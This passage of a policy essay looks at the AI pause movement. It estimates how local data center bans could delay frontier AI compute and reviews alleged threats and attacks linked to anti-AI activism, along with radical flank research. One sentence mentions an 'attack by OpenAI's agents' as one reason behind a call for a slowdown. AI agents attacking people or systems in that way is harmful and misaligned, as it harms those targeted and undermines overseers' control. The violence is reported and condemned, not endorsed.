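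Developers abandon some sites for good. In Clayton County, Georgia, a developer dropped a planned data center and decided to pursue housing instead, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). The developers of the Digital Gateway, a 1,760-acre complex first proposed in 2022 for Prince William County, withdrew from a long legal battle. Less than a week later, the county's supervisors voted 8–0 against the even larger project mentioned above. But Mountain Media News' *Prince William supervisors reject Dulles Cloud South data center proposal* also reports that the county already has more than 40 data centers, with dozens more on the way. A technology company that loses a site still wants the computing power and will probably look for it elsewhere.

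### How long the delay might be

The public counts don't show what share of blocked projects reappear, so any estimate of the delay has to assume one. Suppose opponents block 20 percent of the computing power developers had planned to have running by a given date, and 60 percent of that blocked power arrives a year late, after a move or a redesign, while the rest never arrives. Developers would then be 20 percent short of their plan for a year and 8 percent short after that.

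If we also assume that computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 8 percent a month, an 8 percent shortfall delays it by a little over a month. The exact delay in months is 12 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*), where *s* is the missing share, *g* is the yearly growth factor and ln is the natural logarithm. The table also gives the delay if computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year.

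| Shortfall | Delay at 2.5 times a year | Delay at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent, for the first year | 2.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 8 percent, afterward | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |

With the faster growth, the lasting delay is 1.1 months, slightly shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic chose to postpone training its next model.

The example treats all blocked sites as equally useful for frontier AI, although some would have hosted ordinary cloud services. It also applies the 20 percent to all the computing power planned for that date, including what already exists. If computing power grows 2.5 times in a year, 60 percent of the year-end total is new. Blocking 20 percent of only the new part leaves developers 12 percent short of the planned total, which delays them by 1.7 months.

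However, the example assumes the blocking happens once. If opponents permanently removed 8 percent every year, the delay would grow by about 1.1 months a year and reach five and a half months after five years. That would require towns to keep rejecting data centers at a high rate even as developers offered them more money.

### What the bans leave alone

A ban on new data centers doesn't shut down existing ones, and many approved projects will go ahead despite the November elections. A zoning ban, unlike the Sanders bill, probably doesn't stop a company from replacing the chips in an existing data center with faster ones.

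Better algorithms also let a company train an equally capable model with less computing power. If algorithms contributed as much to progress each year as the growth in hardware, and the bans didn't slow their improvement, the delays in the example would be half as long, and the lasting delay would be only about two weeks. A shortage of computing power might slow the experiments used to find better algorithms, but it would also give researchers more reason to look for them.

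A developer short of computing power can limit customers' use to keep its next training run on schedule, and zoning boards do not regulate what it does with unreleased models. A shortage could therefore make chatbots slower or more expensive for the public before it delayed the systems the pause movement fears most.

### If power is the bottleneck

The delay could be longer than the year that the example assumes for most blocked capacity, because developers are already short of electricity. If a new grid connection takes five years or more, a developer who loses a site that already has one can't replace it within a year.

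Goldman Sachs expects the electricity demand of American data centers to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, growing about 1.5-fold a year, according to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Computing power should grow faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity, but the table's slower column covers the case where it doesn't. The bank also expects only about 60 percent of the capacity planned for next year to open on time. Some of the projects that opponents delay would have been late anyway, so adding the two delays together would overstate the slowdown.

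Opposition may also affect projects that nobody has protested against yet. Dagens PS reports that American banks and asset managers now examine local support and permits closely before lending money for a data center.

The elections raised estimates of how much data center construction might be lost. On election night, Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, said that roughly 25 to 35 percent of next year's American data center construction could be at risk. The investment bank Evercore ISI calculates that Texas, Georgia and Ohio, whose new governors had promised to slow or pause construction, account for more than 40 percent of planned US capacity. Hindustan Times reported that by the morning after the elections, senior leaders at OpenAI were discussing whether to lower expectations for the company's data center capacity in 2027.

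Even Gerstner's figures imply a fairly short delay for a single year. If developers' total computing power would otherwise have grown to 2.5 times its starting level, losing 25 to 35 percent of the expected increase would put them two to three months behind at the end of the year. Gerstner said only that this construction was at risk. Other analysts expected a milder effect. Stephen Dover of Franklin Templeton told CBS News that expansion would be "tempered a bit, but probably not a lot", and Oxford Economics expected future projects to take longer.

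All these forecasts came before any of the new governors had taken office. Data Center Watch found that 12 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums, according to the Associated Press. But a promised pause in construction could last six months or four years. Texas matters most because it has 25 to 30 percent of the data center capacity expected to open by 2030. Gordon Johnson of the investment adviser GLJ Research thinks Gina Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 gigawatts there, because she only needs to keep Greg Abbott's suspension in place. But the pause she promised is temporary, so construction could resume under water and electricity rules that don't limit AI training.

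## Whether militancy and violence hurt the pause movement

Most opponents of AI rely on votes, zoning hearings, lawsuits and marches. But in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices over an alleged threat from an activist. In one week of April 2026, someone shot at the home of a city councilman who supported a data center, and someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Journalists linked both the alleged threat and the firebomb to groups that want to stop frontier AI.

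### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", according to Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). An OpenAI employee warned colleagues on Slack that a Stop AI activist "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", as quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*.

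Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. The group expelled him and alerted the police and the large AI companies, although it said it knew of no specific threat. He missed a court hearing on the day of the lockdown, according to Techdirt. He and two other members were facing trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. No attack followed. He was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

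### Two attacks in one week

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired at least 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a Democratic councilman in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No data centers." He and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. Gibson had backed a $500 million data center in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it days earlier. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", according to Wu's Washington Post report, *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. The gunman was still unknown in July, according to Omni. The note is the only public evidence of a motive, and it points to a local dispute rather than fear of superintelligence.

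The firebomb on 10 April set fire to a gate at Altman's home and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document containing threats against AI executives and a warning of "impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WTOP News. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces two federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. His lawyer told reporters that prosecutors were "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to win the support of a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's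 *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

On 8 July a judge set 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not seeking that at the time.

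Two days after the firebomb, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home. Jasmine Sun counted this as a second attack on him. But according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, and they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. The shot is therefore poor evidence of a campaign against AI executives.

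### How the groups and the public reacted

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said he had no role in the organization and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), another Associated Press report. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A peaceful campaigner could have written the same sentence, so a moderator would have had trouble treating it as a threat.

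He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman says is PauseAI's largest funder.

The attack still drew some attention away from PauseAI US. Holly Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she faced questions about Altman's house after she landed. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. But she thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing gives people "something other than violence to do."

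Many people online were less troubled by the attack. One Instagram user asked where to contribute to a bail fund, and others joked about the firebomb, apparently under their real names. Transformer compares this with the admiration for Luigi Mangione after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024. These comments don't show how common approval was, since people who were appalled had less reason to post a joke. But they suggest that some of the anger came from outside the groups most worried about extinction, whose members mostly condemned the attack.

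The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who wants safety campaigners to reach ordinary people through everyday worries, as its director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later, clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs, and the center parted ways with him. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the danger. His case shows how quickly an organization that depends on expert credibility will drop someone over such language, even someone it hired to speak to the public.

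### What happens to moderates when others are militant

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's militant wing changes support for its moderate wing. Militants may raise that support by making moderates look reasonable by comparison, or reduce it by making the whole movement look dangerous.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that militants helped the moderates in their movement. They ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical,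 identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, an increase of about 37 people in a sample of this size. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, since the whole country could see the protests on the news, so something else that happened that month might explain some of the change. One of the researchers, James Özden of Social Change Lab, has ties to climate activism.

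Neither study justifies violence, even on strategic grounds. Just Stop Oil blocked traffic and didn't attack anyone. The experiments did include violent tactics, but participants read short descriptions that clearly separated the two groups, a distinction that news reports and political opponents often blur. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, *Agenda Seeding*, found that nonviolent protests moved nearby white voters toward the Democrats, while violent ones moved them toward the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Wasow measured votes rather than support for a moderate organization, so his results don't necessarily contradict the experiments. But his measure is more relevant to a pause, because a pause needs votes.

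The best case for a helpful radical flank in the pause movement is Stop AI's civil disobedience. A court convicted one of its organizers, Wynd Kaufmyn, in June 2026 for a protest in which she locked OpenAI's doors, and she began a seven-day jail term on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. (Police had booked another Stop AI founder, Guido Reichstadter, into jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI, so "first" presumably means the first person sentenced to jail.) Her protest was closer to Just Stop Oil's than to the events of April, and PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, could look moderate by comparison.

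However, people have to be able to tell the groups apart. Many Britons already knew Friends of the Earth, but few Americans are likely to know how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. The names are similar, and both of Stop AI's founders used to be involved in PauseAI. Elmore says she expelled them because they wanted to break the law. She expects the public to learn the difference as AI gets more attention, but until then blame for one group can easily fall on the other.

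The firebombing fits the theory even less well. Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's own server and was not a spokesman for a rival faction that PauseAI could contrast itself with.

### Leicht's missing moderates

The radical flank effect also requires a moderate wing to help, and Leicht doubts that the pause movement has one in Congress. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the Sanders moratorium within hours rather than proposing a milder version, and their response included the phrases "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht adds that a proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin, another moderate, hardly seemed to be about the same issues.

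He also thinks a diluted demand achieves much less in AI than in climate policy, where almost any law that cuts emissions helps. A moderate who borrowed from the campaign against AI would probably adopt its popular arguments about jobs and leave out extinction, and a diluted pause could push development abroad.

Leicht is probably right about the moratorium. But if the shared goal is to keep dangerous AI systems under control, there are many moderates. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents, Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests and outside evaluators, and six technology companies have promised to bring in auditors. Leicht's own plan starts with transparency and moves on to audits. These are all softer means to an end that PauseAI shares, which is how Leicht defines a moderate wing.

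It is harder to show that the demand for a pause helped them. New York's transparency law dates from 2025, before Sanders introduced his bill, and Amodei attributed his call for a slowdown to faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents. In the 2022 experiments, a radical agenda without radical tactics did not help the moderate group, and PauseAI combines its radical demand with lawful marches and letters. This suggests that Stop AI's blockades are more likely than PauseAI's proposed treaty to make audits look reasonable.

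Even if militants strengthen the position of groups that look more moderate, the pause movement may not benefit. The beneficiary could be PauseAI, or a company that offers auditors as the sensible alternative to a pause. Amodei already presents pacing partly by explaining why he rejects a halt. If audits gain support this way, campaigners who regard them as a step toward a treaty could count that as a success, but those who think audits will reduce the pressure for a treaty could not.

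### Whether extinction warnings lead to violence

After the firebombing, Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, promised to treat it as "an act of domestic terrorism." In July, American security agencies were worried about anti-AI groups influenced by scientists' apocalyptic warnings, according to *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, a report for the Israeli site ynet (קאהאן, 2026). The report links this worry to Kirchner's disappearance and to fears of attacks on technology companies and computing infrastructure. Critics of the pause movement and researchers who study extremism disagree about whether such warnings should include campaign groups.

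Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, thinks militancy and violence hurt it. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that anxious young people "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence." She regards the lockdown at OpenAI as a warning the movement should have heeded.

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warns against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks dismissing their concerns is dangerous, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, thinks data centers have become a target for extremists with anti-technology,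 anti-government or environmental motives, according to IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot*. Those extremists would include people with no connection to PauseAI.

Weiss-Blatt's argument is somewhat persuasive in Moreno-Gama's case if he wrote the document, which apparently uses the movement's main fear to justify killing. Someone who believes a few named executives are about to kill everyone has an obvious, if terrible, argument for attacking them. But if he was psychotic, he might have fixated on another cause instead. The shooting in Indianapolis also suggests that a dispute over a building can be enough to provoke violence. Transformer points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not produced the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people.

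Campaigners can reduce the risk of violence without toning down their estimate of the danger from AI. They can explain that violence wouldn't achieve its aim, because attacking one executive wouldn't stop his company from training models, let alone its rivals, and would make it harder to ask governments for a treaty that might. They can also blame the race between companies rather than the character of the people running them. This may lose them some support, because Social Change Lab found that anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, and people get angrier at individuals than at competition between companies.

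### Support after April

A poll that asked the same question about PauseAI by name before and after 10 April would be the most direct test of the damage. Broader polls show no sign of a collapse in support for its cause. In the Annenberg surveys, demand for more regulation held steady from spring to summer, and opposition to local data centers kept rising even though the shooting at Gibson's home had linked that opposition to violence. But the attacks might have slowed the rise, and people can favor regulation while thinking worse of those who campaign for it.

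Opponents of data centers in Indianapolis have kept pressing Gibson by lawful means. In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned him and other councilors to expect opposition at election time, and by December data centers were driving campaigns against incumbents, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). The shooting evidently didn't stop challengers from raising the subject.

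Any harm the firebombing did to PauseAI's recruitment was also too small to prevent the surge in sign-ups later in the year, when the news favored the movement. But new volunteers are the people least likely to have been put off. The senators and officials whom PauseAI needs for a treaty may have reacted differently, and they can decline a meeting without saying why.

Nobody was hurt in any of the three incidents. A killing would get far more coverage, and police and journalists would look much harder at the killer's contacts with campaign groups. The mild public reaction to what happened in April is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a killing.
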